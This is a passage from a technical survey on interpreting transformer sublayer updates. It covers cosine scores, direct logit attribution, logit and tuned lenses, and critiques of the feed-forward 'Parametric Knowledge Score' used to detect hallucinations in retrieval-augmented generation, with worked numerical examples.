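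They also note that a difference can do several things at once, while c gives only their combined effect. Adding (−3, 0, 3) to (3, 4, 0) removes the first coordinate and writes a new third one, but c is −0.42 and reflects only the removal. Opposing changes can also cancel. The difference (−1, 0.75, 0) weakens the first coordinate and strengthens the second, so the cosine is exactly zero even though no new coordinate is written.

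The other limit is that the directions of different features may overlap, since under the superposition hypothesis models represent more features than they have dimensions. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the state contains only A and a sublayer writes B, c is 0.6. The sublayer has added a new feature, but this value would usually be read as a sign that it strengthened A.

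A cosine near zero is also weak evidence of new information because unrelated vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Lombardo and colleagues found that whole-block updates were nearly perpendicular to the preceding state at all depths in eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. In seven of the eight, the updates were closest to perpendicular in the long middle phase. The effective rank of the hidden states was roughly stable in that phase, and they concluded that the updates were overriding existing candidates for the next token rather than expanding the set of directions in use.

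### The predictable part of an update and the remainder

*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) instead splits an update into a part that can be predicted from the token's own state and a remainder. The study concerns whole layers, not single attention or feed-forward sublayers. For a given token state, Yoo found similar states from the same layer, usually 64, and fitted a simple map from these states to their updated versions. The map could use only the token's own state. The predictable part of the update is the map's prediction minus the starting state, and the remainder is the actual updated state minus the prediction.

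Yoo applied this to seven small models: DistilGPT2, four Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and two Mamba models, which have no attention. The full update pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the predictable part, while the remainder was often more than 60 degrees away from it. Some of this angle may come from the method, since least-squares fitting tends to leave errors at right angles to the fitted values.

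Yoo replaced the layer's real output with the map's prediction, ran the remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between the old and new next-word probabilities, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. Yoo then checked whether larger prediction errors went with larger changes in the output, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking the cases by either quantity gives the same order. The correlations were often above 0.7 and reached about 0.95 in larger models. Averaged over layers, they ranged from 0.32 in DistilGPT2 to 0.91 in Pythia-70M, with five of the seven models above 0.8.

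Yoo concludes that functionally significant computation is concentrated in the remainder. The correlations alone don't establish this, because a larger prediction error is also a larger disturbance to the hidden state, and larger disturbances usually change the output more. Replacing the remainder with random vectors of the same length would help to separate the effect of its content from the effect of its size. For linear maps, the correlation also fell from 0.80 in low-error cases to 0.59 in middling cases and 0.06 in high-error cases. Small neural networks, which can fit more complicated changes, still gave a correlation of 0.53 in the high-error cases.

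The remainder can include non-linear changes that the chosen map cannot reproduce, and a more flexible map would leave less of it, so it does not measure attention either. The correlations also don't support using the length of the full difference as a measure of importance. Yoo correlated output changes with the size of the prediction error, which is small for a long update that the map predicts well.

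## Reading the difference as words

In the running example, a sublayer adds (0, 0, 0.5) to the state (3, 4, 0), and the cosine score of 0.005 makes this difference look negligible. To see how such a difference could affect the model's predictions, researchers often translate it into words with the unembedding matrix. Direct logit attribution multiplies the difference itself by this matrix. Another method applies the logit lens to the states before and after the sublayer, treating each as if it were the final state, and compares the two resulting distributions over words. Inconsistent naming makes the two methods easier to confuse. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), for example, projects the outputs of single components and calls this the logit lens.

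### Direct logit attribution

In a pre-norm model, the final state h_L is the sum of the token's embedding e and all n sublayer differences. With s for this state's root mean square and g for RMSNorm's learned scale, the logit for a word w is the dot product of the normalised state with u_w, the unembedding's direction for that word:

```
h_L        = e + d_1 + d_2 + ... + d_n
logit_w    = u_w · (g ⊙ h_L) / s

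DLA_w(d_i) = u_w · (g ⊙ d_i) / s
```

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Every term has the same s, taken from the model's actual final state, so the scores of the embedding and all the sublayers add up exactly to the logit. A model with 80 blocks has 161 scores per word, and the scores of any group of sublayers can be summed.

Suppose we leave out the normalisation and the vocabulary has only two words, "Warsaw" with the direction (0, 0, 4) and "Poland" with the direction (0.2, 0.1, 0).

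| | Before | Difference | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warsaw" logit | 0 | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Poland" logit | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "Warsaw" probability | 0.27 | | 0.73 |

The sublayer turned the state by less than six degrees, but this reversed the model's preference because the unembedding gives the third coordinate a large weight.

Whether a word becomes more probable depends on the other words' scores as well as its own. *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers* (Yu, 2023) gives an example with three words whose logits are 1, 2 and 3. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Adding 5 to the third word raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.88 if the first two words receive 1 and 4, but to 0.95 if they receive 4 and 1. A common remedy is to subtract the score of a rival word. In the table, "Warsaw" gains 2.0 over "Poland", which is exactly the change in the logarithm of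 the ratio of their probabilities.

The choice of comparison word can change which sublayers appear to matter. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Yu found that attention sublayers 12 to 15 of a 16-layer model helped to separate "Paris" from "London", another capital, while feed-forward sublayers 11 to 13 helped to separate it from "Bordeaux", another French city.

TransformerLens computes these scores with `logit_attrs`, which optionally accepts a rival word. The library's documentation example contains a mistake that is easy to repeat. The code finds the highest score across ten components and seven token positions together, then treats its index, 5, as a component number. This gives attention in block 3, but index 5 of the flattened array is the embedding at the sixth token. Selecting one token position first avoids the problem.

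Holding s fixed gives an exact breakdown of the output, but only an approximate prediction of what would happen without the sublayer. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that treating the norm's scale as a constant does not alter the computed result. But removing a difference would change the final state's length, which would change the scale applied to everything else. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the scores of attention heads with their measured direct effects, the effects when every later sublayer keeps its original output. In the original model, the scores were off by about 49 per cent of the true effect on average, with a confidence interval of 30 to 66 per cent. In a version retrained to work without layer normalisation, the error was zero.

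*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* reports a more reassuring result. Its projections were largely similar to the measured direct effects and differed mainly in magnitude. The two results are compatible if the scores usually identify the right components but are inaccurate about how much each contributes. In that case, ranking sublayers by direct logit attribution is safer than claiming that one of them supplied 40 per cent of a logit.

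### Comparing the states before and after

The logit lens gives each state a complete distribution over words:

```
p_before = softmax( W_U · Norm(h) )
p_after  = softmax( W_U · Norm(h + d) )
```

Here W_U is the whole unembedding matrix, and the final norm computes a new scale for each state. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count the characters in a word. It takes such readings just before attention and just before the feed-forward sublayer to find where the model suppresses the correct answer. The TransformerLens function for this, `accumulated_resid`, leaves out the state between the two sublayers unless the user sets `incl_mid=True`.

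The simplest comparison uses a word's rank. TransformerLens gives an example with a very small model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". Before the first block, 4,442 words scored higher than "road". That number was 78 before block 6, 387 after it, and 6 after the last block. Ranks are easy to understand, but a word can pass hundreds of others with negligible probabilities without becoming much more likely itself.

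Yu recommends the change in log probability, log p_after(w) − log p_before(w). In early layers, the right word usually has a tiny probability, so adding a helpful vector barely raises it, while adding the same vector in a later layer can raise it a great deal. Taking logarithms reduces this disadvantage for early layers. In the running example, the log probability of "Warsaw" rises by 1.0, half the rise in its logit, because the larger logit also increases the softmax denominator.

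To compare the whole distributions, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It measures how far each distribution lies from their average, M:

```
M        = (P + Q) / 2
JSD(P,Q) = ½ Σ_w P(w) log( P(w)/M(w) ) + ½ Σ_w Q(w) log( Q(w)/M(w) )
```

With natural logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 nats for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no word in common. In the running example, P is (0.27, 0.73), Q is (0.73, 0.27) and M is (0.5, 0.5), which gives about 0.11 nats. The divergence measures how much the distribution changed, but not the direction of the change or the words involved, so it would be the same if the sublayer had lowered "Warsaw" from 0.73 to 0.27. The Parametric Knowledge Score, a proposed sign that a feed-forward sublayer is recalling a fact, is based on this divergence.

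These comparisons are not additive in the way that direct logit attribution is. Suppose that a later sublayer adds (0, 0, 0.5) again:

| Measure for "Warsaw" | First addition | Second addition | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rise in probability | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Rise in log probability | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.26 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

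The increases in probability add up to the total, but two sublayers that write identical vectors receive different amounts of credit depending only on which comes first. The divergences do not add up to the total. Log probability is also biased towards early contributions once a word is close to certain.

Normalisation is another reason the logit lens and direct logit attribution can disagree. Adding (6, 8, 0) to (3, 4, 0) changes only the state's length, which normalisation removes, so the logit lens shows no change. Direct logit attribution gives "Poland" a score of 2.0 divided by s. Both results are correct, because the addition changes nothing if the model stops there, but it remains in the final sum and makes "Poland" harder for later sublayers to displace.

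### Where the readings came from

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, which applied GPT-2's final decoding step to the output of each of its 48 blocks. Very early readings were sometimes nonsense. Later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, then increasingly good guesses, and were often close to the final distribution well before the last block. For example, after "model with 175", an intermediate reading favoured "million", although the final prediction was a comma and the text continued with "billion".

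The post also found that the states almost never looked like the input token, even after one block. Its evidence was the KL divergence from the final distribution, which fell abruptly after the input and then declined smoothly. Two readers objected that KL divergence depends on which distribution it starts from. Measured from the input instead, the jump was far smaller, and some input tokens kept fairly high ranks. (Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions, so it avoids this particular ambiguity.)

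Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to the feed-forward difference in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They wrote E(x + o) = Ex + Eo, where E is the unembedding, x is the state and o is the sublayer's output, so the output adds Eo to the word scores. They then split o into a sum of sub-updates, each a weighted row of the sublayer's output matrix.

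To test whether people could interpret the scores, graduate students looked for patterns among the 30 highest-scoring words of sampled vectors. A pattern had to cover at least four words. The percentages below are the shares of top words that fitted one:

| Vectors projected | GPT-2 | 16-layer Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Single sub-updates | 36.7 | 55.1 |
| Random vectors | 16 | 22.7 |
| Whole feed-forward outputs, without stopwords | 11.8 | 19.7 |
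| Whole feed-forward outputs, with stopwords | 46 | 39.4 |

Individual sub-updates often corresponded to recognisable concepts, such as drinks or pronouns. The whole output, which is the sublayer difference, did no better than random vectors once the count excluded common function words and punctuation. Geva and colleagues call its projection uninterpretable. A list of top words is therefore a poor summary of what a whole sublayer added. Such lists also need a baseline such as random vectors, since every vector has 30 highest-scoring words and people can find patterns in many of these lists. The arithmetic of direct logit attribution is unaffected, because it gives the difference's score for "Warsaw" whether or not the top 30 words form a pattern.

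In GPT-2, the ten largest sub-updates gave the eventual prediction an average score of 1.3 when it took the lead for good, and gave a leading candidate an average score of 0.1 when it lost its place. Geva and colleagues conclude that feed-forward sublayers work mainly by promoting words, and that leading candidates lose their place because other words overtake them, not because they are pushed down. Yu's objection about constant shifts applies here, because raising every rival's score by 2 produces the same probabilities as lowering the leader's by 2. The distinction between promoting and demoting words therefore depends on a zero point that doesn't affect the softmax's output.

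An intervention gives stronger support for reading sub-updates as words. The researchers chose ten vectors in GPT-2 with top words such as "safe" and "thank", and set their weights to a high value throughout generation. On 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, though the model became somewhat less accurate at predicting text in general. Activating ten vectors that an automatic grader had rated as non-toxic lowered the share only to 52.7 per cent, so the top words helped to predict what the vectors would do.

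### Whether intermediate vectors use the final vocabulary

The logit lens relies on the shared-vocabulary assumption more than direct logit attribution does, because it decodes an intermediate state as if it were the final one. Direct logit attribution doesn't require an early sublayer to use the final vocabulary, because the vector that sublayer wrote remains a term in the final sum. If a sublayer's scores are small or scattered, its direct contribution to the logits is too, but it may still affect them through later sublayers.

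nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this might work. Each sublayer adds to the state, so leaving most of it alone is easy and the same coordinates tend to keep their meaning. Weight decay also encourages the model to spread a computation over many small steps. But neither reason forces an intermediate state to be readable. A model could rotate its states at each depth, undo the rotations later and make exactly the same predictions, and the lens would then return nonsense.

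The lens works much better on some models than on others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, unlike in GPT-2, the top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The readings were also consistently biased towards certain words. Averaged over many texts, their word probabilities in GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most depths. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and the far larger Pythia-12B differed by 0.0068 bits.

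Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and an early state lacks this vector. In addition, the directions in which the states vary change with depth, partly because a few very large coordinates appear only in some layers. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A and a learned constant b for each block:

```
TunedLens(h) = softmax( W_U · Norm(A·h + b) )
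```

Training adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between this distribution and the model's final one, while the model itself stays unchanged. The resulting predictions had much less bias and were better at every depth. If we leave out the normalisation, the effect on a sublayer difference is easy to derive:

```
(A·(h + d) + b) − (A·h + b) = A·d
```

Both states need the same translator, so that its constant cancels and the difference depends only on A. Otherwise the result will mix the sublayer's contribution with the change of translator. The tuned lens has one translator per block and none for the state between attention and the feed-forward sublayer. Using a neighbouring translator for that state is reasonable, since Belrose and colleagues found that translators usually transfer to nearby layers with little loss.

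A trained translator can also attribute a later sublayer's effect to an earlier one. Suppose a sublayer in the running example adds (0.5, −1, 0), which scores zero for both "Warsaw" and "Poland". If a later sublayer regularly responds to this direction by adding (0, 0, 0.5), training can build that response into A, and the tuned lens will then show a rise of 2.0 for "Warsaw". This rise is a good forecast of the model's output, but it depends on the later sublayer's response.

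Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens relies on features that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they erased directions that influenced the lens and compared the effects on the lens's output and the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, changes in the lens's output matched changes in the model's output less well at early layers than at late ones.

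The plain logit lens is no more dependable on recent models than on older ones. In the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, Lombardo and colleagues found that it almost never ranked the model's eventual prediction highly until roughly the final fifth of the layers. A trained lens ranked that prediction first about 20 per cent of the time from layer 1. They conclude that predictive information is present early but that the unembedding does not reveal it. Some of the trained lens's early success may instead come from learning which words commonly follow the current token, which it can do even if the model has not yet computed much of a prediction.

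*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) says it is well documented that the logit lens fails at middle layers, and some researchers now limit their use of it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models choose between writing systems, applies it only to the last ten layers and treats the readings as signs of what can be decoded, without claiming direct causal evidence. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highly at layer 10, and that information the model needs may never appear as a top word.

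### Differences that name no word

A sublayer may write information that only later sublayers use, such as a token's grammatical role or a signal to retrieve a fact. In real models, such a sublayer's vector rarely scores zero for every word, unlike (0.5, −1, 0) in the example with a two-word vocabulary. Reading it as words usually gives a list of unrelated words, much like the list for a vector that does nothing.

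In the France example, Yu found that the feed-forward contributions that directly raised the score of "Paris" were mostly in layers 11 to 13, while those that mattered most by activating later feed-forward sublayers were mainly in layers 0 to 3. This is one sentence in one model, but it illustrates how a sublayer can help to produce a word even when its own output doesn't resemble that word.

Nadaf (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, using function vectors for 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A function vector is the average hidden state on prompts with 15 worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding it to the hidden state can make a model perform the task, such as giving the past tense of a verb. Even vectors that produced correct answers more than 90 per cent of the time projected to incoherent lists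 of words. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than its answers.

A function vector is computed by comparing prompts, and a sublayer difference by comparing two points in one run, but both are vectors in the residual stream and can be projected onto the vocabulary in the same way. The function-vector result is therefore good evidence that a vector can matter greatly even when its projection gives no relevant word.

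Nadaf claims more broadly that steering can succeed even when the logit lens doesn't show the correct answer at any layer, which happened in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model. The evidence for this is less clear, because the main comparison applied the lens to runs without the added vector, in which the model may not have been computing the answer. The two methods were also scored differently. For most tasks, steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens counted as correct only if the answer was among the candidates for the next token.

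Translators that could rescale and shift each coordinate closed only one of 14 such gaps. Unlike the full tuned lens, they could not mix coordinates, so they would have missed information in a rotated form. A small neural network trained to find the answer in the hidden states succeeded in five of the ten cases, so in those five the information was present in a form that the unembedding could not decode.

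## A test case: feed-forward differences as a sign of recalled knowledge

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers questions using documents retrieved into its prompt, but it can also draw on knowledge stored in its weights during training. Even when the documents are accurate and relevant, models sometimes make claims that the documents don't support. Knowing how much stored knowledge a model adds at each step could help explain and catch these errors. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) proposes measuring this amount by the change across each feed-forward sublayer. This use relies on the sublayer difference more heavily than those described so far, because it treats a single number as a measure of recalled knowledge.

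### The Parametric Knowledge Score

Sun and colleagues start from the view that feed-forward sublayers store facts, for which they cite Geva and colleagues' work on key-value memories. They apply the logit lens to the states before and after the sublayer and take the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two readings, q(h_mid) and q(h_next):

```
PKS(l, t) = JSD( q(h_mid), q(h_next) )
```

This is the Parametric Knowledge Score of the feed-forward sublayer in block l at token t. The score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens. A companion measure, the External Context Score, covers the attention heads. For each head, it takes the 10 per cent of document tokens that receive the most attention, averages their final hidden states, and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the final hidden state of token t. A high value is supposed to mean that the model used the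 documents.

The main analysis used Llama-2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked unsupported content. In the later blocks, feed-forward scores were higher for answers with unsupported content than for the rest. Sun and colleagues named the late sublayers whose scores correlated strongly with these errors "Knowledge FFNs", and concluded that the errors occur when these sublayers add too much stored knowledge. But they chose the sublayers for this correlation, without testing what they store. They also acknowledge that the two scores may not be exact and call them "intuitive proxies".

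Their detector adds up the Knowledge FFNs' scores and subtracts the scores of selected attention heads, with a weight for each group. The table gives its AUC on RAGTruth, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen answer with an error higher than a randomly chosen answer without one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Feed-forward score alone | Attention score alone | Both |
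|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

A version that scores longer chunks of text reached an AUC of 0.746 on Llama 2 7B, slightly above the best competing method at 0.729. The feed-forward score predicts errors, but adding it to the attention score raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. On a second dataset, Dolly, the feed-forward score did better than the attention score for Llama 3 8B, at 0.633 against 0.611.

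The number of sublayers in the detector also varied. Tuning selected 30 of Llama 3 8B's 32 feed-forward sublayers for the token-level detector on RAGTruth, but only one for the same model on Dolly. If 30 of 32 sublayers count as Knowledge FFNs, the term no longer refers to a distinct group of late sublayers.

### What amplification can test

To test whether the relationship is causal, Sun and colleagues multiplied the outputs of five Knowledge FFNs by ten and measured the change in the model's loss on answers without errors. (The loss is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability.) As controls, they did the same to feed-forward sublayers in adjacent blocks. Amplifying the Knowledge FFNs changed the loss significantly more.

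Amplifying the output tests the claim about excess better than removing it would, because removal cannot show what happens when there is too much. But amplification does not show whether the normal amount does harm. Suppose that, before a feed-forward sublayer, the right word has a logit of 2, a vague alternative has 3 and a wrong name has −5. The sublayer adds 2, 0 and 3 to these logits, and we ignore normalisation and later sublayers.

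| Output multiplied by | Right word | Alternative | Wrong name | Probability of right word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 2 | 3 | −5 | 0.27 |
| 1 (normal) | 4 | 3 | −2 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 22 | 3 | 25 | 0.05 |

This sublayer helps the model give the right answer, yet amplifying it tenfold makes that answer very unlikely. Amplifying a sublayer that normally makes the right answer less likely could have the same result. Removing the sublayer would distinguish the two cases, because the right answer's probability would fall if the sublayer normally helps and rise if it normally hurts.

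Another problem is that Sun and colleagues chose controls from nearby depths without matching them for output length. Multiplying an output by ten adds nine extra copies of it to the hidden state, so a longer output vector causes a larger disturbance. Longer outputs also often change the vocabulary reading more, so scaling the Knowledge FFNs may simply have disturbed the hidden state more than scaling the controls did. Adding random vectors of the same length would help to rule this out.

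A second intervention came closer to removal. When a token's predicted risk of error passed a threshold, Sun and colleagues scaled the Knowledge FFNs' outputs down to a fifth or a half of their normal size, depending on the dataset. They report that this reduced errors somewhat, as judged by GPT-4o. However, they also amplified the selected attention heads by a factor of five or two at the same time, so either change could have caused the improvement.

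### Larger differences at correct citations

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, examined a narrower kind of error, in which a model cites a document that does not support its claim. They object that the logit lens is an unreliable way to read intermediate states, and measure the sublayer differences directly instead. With a for the attention output and m for the feed-forward output, two of their four scores are:

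```
Parametric Force Score  = ‖m‖
Pathway Alignment Score = (a · m) / (‖a‖ ‖m‖)
```

The first score is the raw norm of the feed-forward difference, which tends to grow with depth. The second is the cosine between the attention and feed-forward differences in the same block. Dassen and colleagues interpret a value near 1 as the two sublayers reinforcing each other, a value near 0 as the two doing unrelated work, and a value near −1 as the feed-forward sublayer cancelling what attention retrieved. The other two scores measure how similar the citation's hidden state is to those of the source documents and how much attention goes to the first token of the prompt.

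Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote reports on topics from NeuCLIR 2024, a retrieval benchmark, with up to 15 documents in the prompt. Each score comes from a single token, the digit in a citation such as "[Source: 1]". Llama 3.1 70B labeled the citations as correct or false. The 3B model produced 208 correct and 93 false citations, and the 8B model produced 465 and 107. In a sample of 100, the 70B model's agreement with human assessors averaged a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is nearly as high as the assessors' agreement with each other. Some labels will still be wrong, though, and there are only about a hundred false citations per model.

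Logistic regression on all four scores gave an AUC of 0.715 on the 3B model and 0.737 on the 8B model. Dassen and colleagues also tested the two *ReDeEP* scores on the same citations and got 0.668 on the 3B model and 0.536 on the 8B model. Their headline improvement of up to 37.5 per cent is the rise from 0.536 to 0.737. A different classifier raised the *ReDeEP* result to 0.613 on the 8B model, and a simple measure of the model's uncertainty reached 0.671 without any classifier. The new detector is therefore better, but by less than the headline figure. Its precision on the 8B model was 0.334, so about two in three of the citations it flagged were correct.

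The Parametric Force Score was higher for correct citations in both models and with all three classifiers tested. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that m was longer in every block, because the method combines the values from all blocks into one summary, which can be a trend such as a slope. Dassen and colleagues suggest that a long feed-forward vector reflects the model confirming the document's claim from its own knowledge.

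The alignment result is less consistent. Correct citations had higher alignment in the 3B model. In the 8B model, their alignment was higher under two classifiers but lower under the third, logistic regression, which performed best. Dassen and colleagues conclude from the lower value that larger models cite correctly by having the two sublayers contribute different information. All three classifiers were given the same citations, so the disagreement presumably comes from which summary of the score each one used, and the conclusion about larger models is therefore tentative.

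Dassen and colleagues report no interventions of their own, but cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's factual output by intervening on feed-forward sublayers. That work supports the view that these sublayers can hold facts, but does not show that a longer output vector contains more of them. In their case study, a model correctly states a dose of 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg. They describe the feed-forward contribution as strong here too, and attribute it to the model using its own memory instead of the document. They therefore interpret a strong contribution as confirmation when the citation is right and as a failure of coordination when it is wrong.

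### Why the two results differ

*ReDeEP* finds that a larger change across the feed-forward sublayer accompanies errors, while *FACTUM* finds that it accompanies correct citations. The studies used different models, measures and tasks and scored different tokens, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

The choice of model is the least likely explanation. The Parametric Knowledge Score still correlated positively, though weakly (0.11), with errors in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of one of the models in *FACTUM*. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation in the same direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model from another family, on questions about company financial reports. Conversely, the *FACTUM* result held for both of its models.

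The measures can diverge even when the sublayer writes exactly the same vector. In the running example, adding (0, 0, 0.5) raised the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.27 to 0.73, for a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.11 nats. Suppose a retrieved document has already led the attention sublayers to raise it to 0.95. The same addition now raises it only to 0.993, and the divergence is 0.009:

| Probability of "Warsaw" before | After | Length of difference | Divergence |
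|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.009 |

The Parametric Knowledge Score is about twelve times lower in the second case, although the sublayer contributes the same vector. Answers that the documents clearly support could therefore have low scores because the model was already nearly certain, rather than because it recalled less. The raw norm does not depend on the starting probabilities, so it could be equal or higher for the same answers.

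Dassen and colleagues could have tested this explanation with the *FACTUM* data, because they computed both measures at the same citation digits. They report the direction of their own scores but not that of the Parametric Knowledge Score. If that score were also higher for correct citations, the choice of measure could not explain the disagreement, but if it were lower, the measure would be the likely cause.

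The task and the token position are harder to separate. Sun and colleagues averaged over all the words of an answer, many of which state facts that a model could have learned in training. But the model's weights cannot contain the number assigned to a document in a particular prompt, so a large feed-forward difference at a citation digit does not reflect recall of the digit itself. It might reflect recall of the cited claim, or some other processing, such as sharpening the prediction of a digit that attention has already selected. Scoring both the digits and the words of the preceding claims in the same reports would help separate the effect of token position from that of the task.

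### The score with and without documents

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, expected the score to rise with a model's confidence in its answer, reasoning that a model that uses more stored knowledge should be more confident. They gave the models no documents to consult, and trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to predict whether each answer was correct using the scores at every layer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers, the AUC was between 0.715 and 0.768 for six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it was between 0.537 and 0.555 for the five models tested, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

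MMLU also tests knowledge, so one might expect a measure of recalled knowledge to work there. It may have failed because the answer is a single letter, and the model may have recalled the relevant knowledge at earlier tokens, much as the content of a claim precedes its citation digit. Classifiers that used logit-lens readings of individual layers reached 0.711 to 0.939 on MMLU, so the hidden states did contain useful information about correctness. These classifiers also did better than the Parametric Knowledge Score on TriviaQA for every model.

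These results do not show that more feed-forward change goes with correctness, because a random forest can use a high score as a sign of either a right or a wrong answer. Without documents, Liu and colleagues took a high score as a sign of confidence. When they added documents, they took it as a sign of poor use of the context, so they subtracted it from the External Context Score to judge how helpful a document was. On average, this combination ranked a correct document above an irrelevant one in 84 per cent of cases.

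Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms*, varied the context more systematically. They asked Qwen2.5-32B about the relatives of public figures and supplied unrelated text, background on the person, evidence from which the model could infer the answer, or the answer itself. The Parametric Knowledge Score was lowest when the context contained the evidence or the answer. The effect was weak. The average Cliff's delta between neighbouring conditions was −0.157, so, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen score from the more helpful condition was lower than one from the less helpful condition about 58 per cent of the time. The External Context Score separated the conditions much better, at 0.624.

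Chen and colleagues read a lower score as less dependence on stored knowledge. But they had chosen family relations that the model was unlikely to have memorised, so when the context didn't help, the model probably had no correct answer to recall. The score was still higher in that case. The model may have retrieved other names or general associations, but we would also expect this result if the score depends on how settled the answer already is.

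Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave a model information about a species' classification in a chain of steps. The score fell as long as each step added information, and levelled off when later steps repeated what the model already had. In a separate system that answers questions using web searches, withholding the search results from the final step raised the score. They call the score a "heuristic proxy" and warn that a low score does not mean the answer is right, since the context may be wrong.

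### Adding knowledge to the weights

Changing what a model has stored comes closer to testing whether the score measures recalled knowledge. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) added adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to the models' feed-forward sublayers and trained them on passages from 2025 news articles. The models' original training data ended before these articles were published, so the original models could not have learned their contents.

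In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapters raised the average Parametric Knowledge Score, mostly in the late layers, as expected if the score measures stored knowledge. But the share of questions the model answered correctly without the passages in the prompt rose only from 7.16 to 9.16 per cent. With the passages in the prompt and no adapters, it was 64 per cent. So the adapters changed the feed-forward outputs but gave the model little knowledge it could use to answer.

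Part of the increase may have come from learning the task's format, because the training data included questions and answers. Tang and colleagues trained a general question-answering adapter for a different experiment. Computing the score for that adapter, or for one trained on unrelated articles, would show how much of the increase depends on the relevant passage's content.

When the prompt also contained the text, adding the adapters raised the score and increased accuracy from 64 to 70 per cent. Here, more feed-forward change went with more correct answers, contrary to the pattern on RAGTruth. The two findings are compatible if the effect of a feed-forward contribution depends on whether it agrees with the document. The Parametric Knowledge Score does not distinguish agreement from disagreement, because the divergence does not show which words gained probability.

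### Prediction and measurement

To predict errors, a score only needs to differ between right and wrong answers on the kind of data it will be used on. A measure of recalled knowledge has to meet stricter conditions. First, it should rise when the model recalls more. Second, it should not change merely because a document has made the answer more certain. Third, if the recalled fact is supposed to have caused the answer, removing the feed-forward contribution should make that answer less likely. The adapter experiment gives some evidence that the Parametric Knowledge Score meets the first condition, although the increase in usable knowledge was small. The "Warsaw" example shows that the score can fail the second, and amplification does not test the third.

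*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaces the vocabulary readings. It argues that a change in word probabilities may exaggerate a change in meaning, because two answers can have the same meaning but very different wording. It trains a probe, a simple classifier on the hidden states, to estimate semantic entropy, which is the model's uncertainty over meanings when it answers the same question repeatedly. The new score is the absolute change in this estimate across the feed-forward sublayer. The paper reports accuracy gains of 3 to 10 per cent over the original detector. But a sublayer can change the model's uncertainty for many reasons, and the absolute value treats an increase and a decrease alike, so better detection does not make the score a better measure of recall.

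Tan and colleagues provide the clearest case of prediction without measurement. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers from financial documents, then ran the answers through Qwen3-0.6B and computed the scores from the smaller model's hidden states. A classifier trained on Qwen's own answers detected errors in GPT-4.1 mini's answers with an F1 score of 75.4 per cent, slightly better than the 74.7 per cent it achieved on Qwen's. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that contain errors with the share of errors that the classifier finds.)

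Those scores came from Qwen's feed-forward sublayers, so they did not measure the knowledge that GPT-4.1 mini had recalled. They may have reflected how low a probability Qwen assigned to the answer given the document. It is also unclear how much the feed-forward scores contributed to this success, since they made up only 28 of the 476 features before Tan and colleagues removed redundant ones. The rest came from attention heads.

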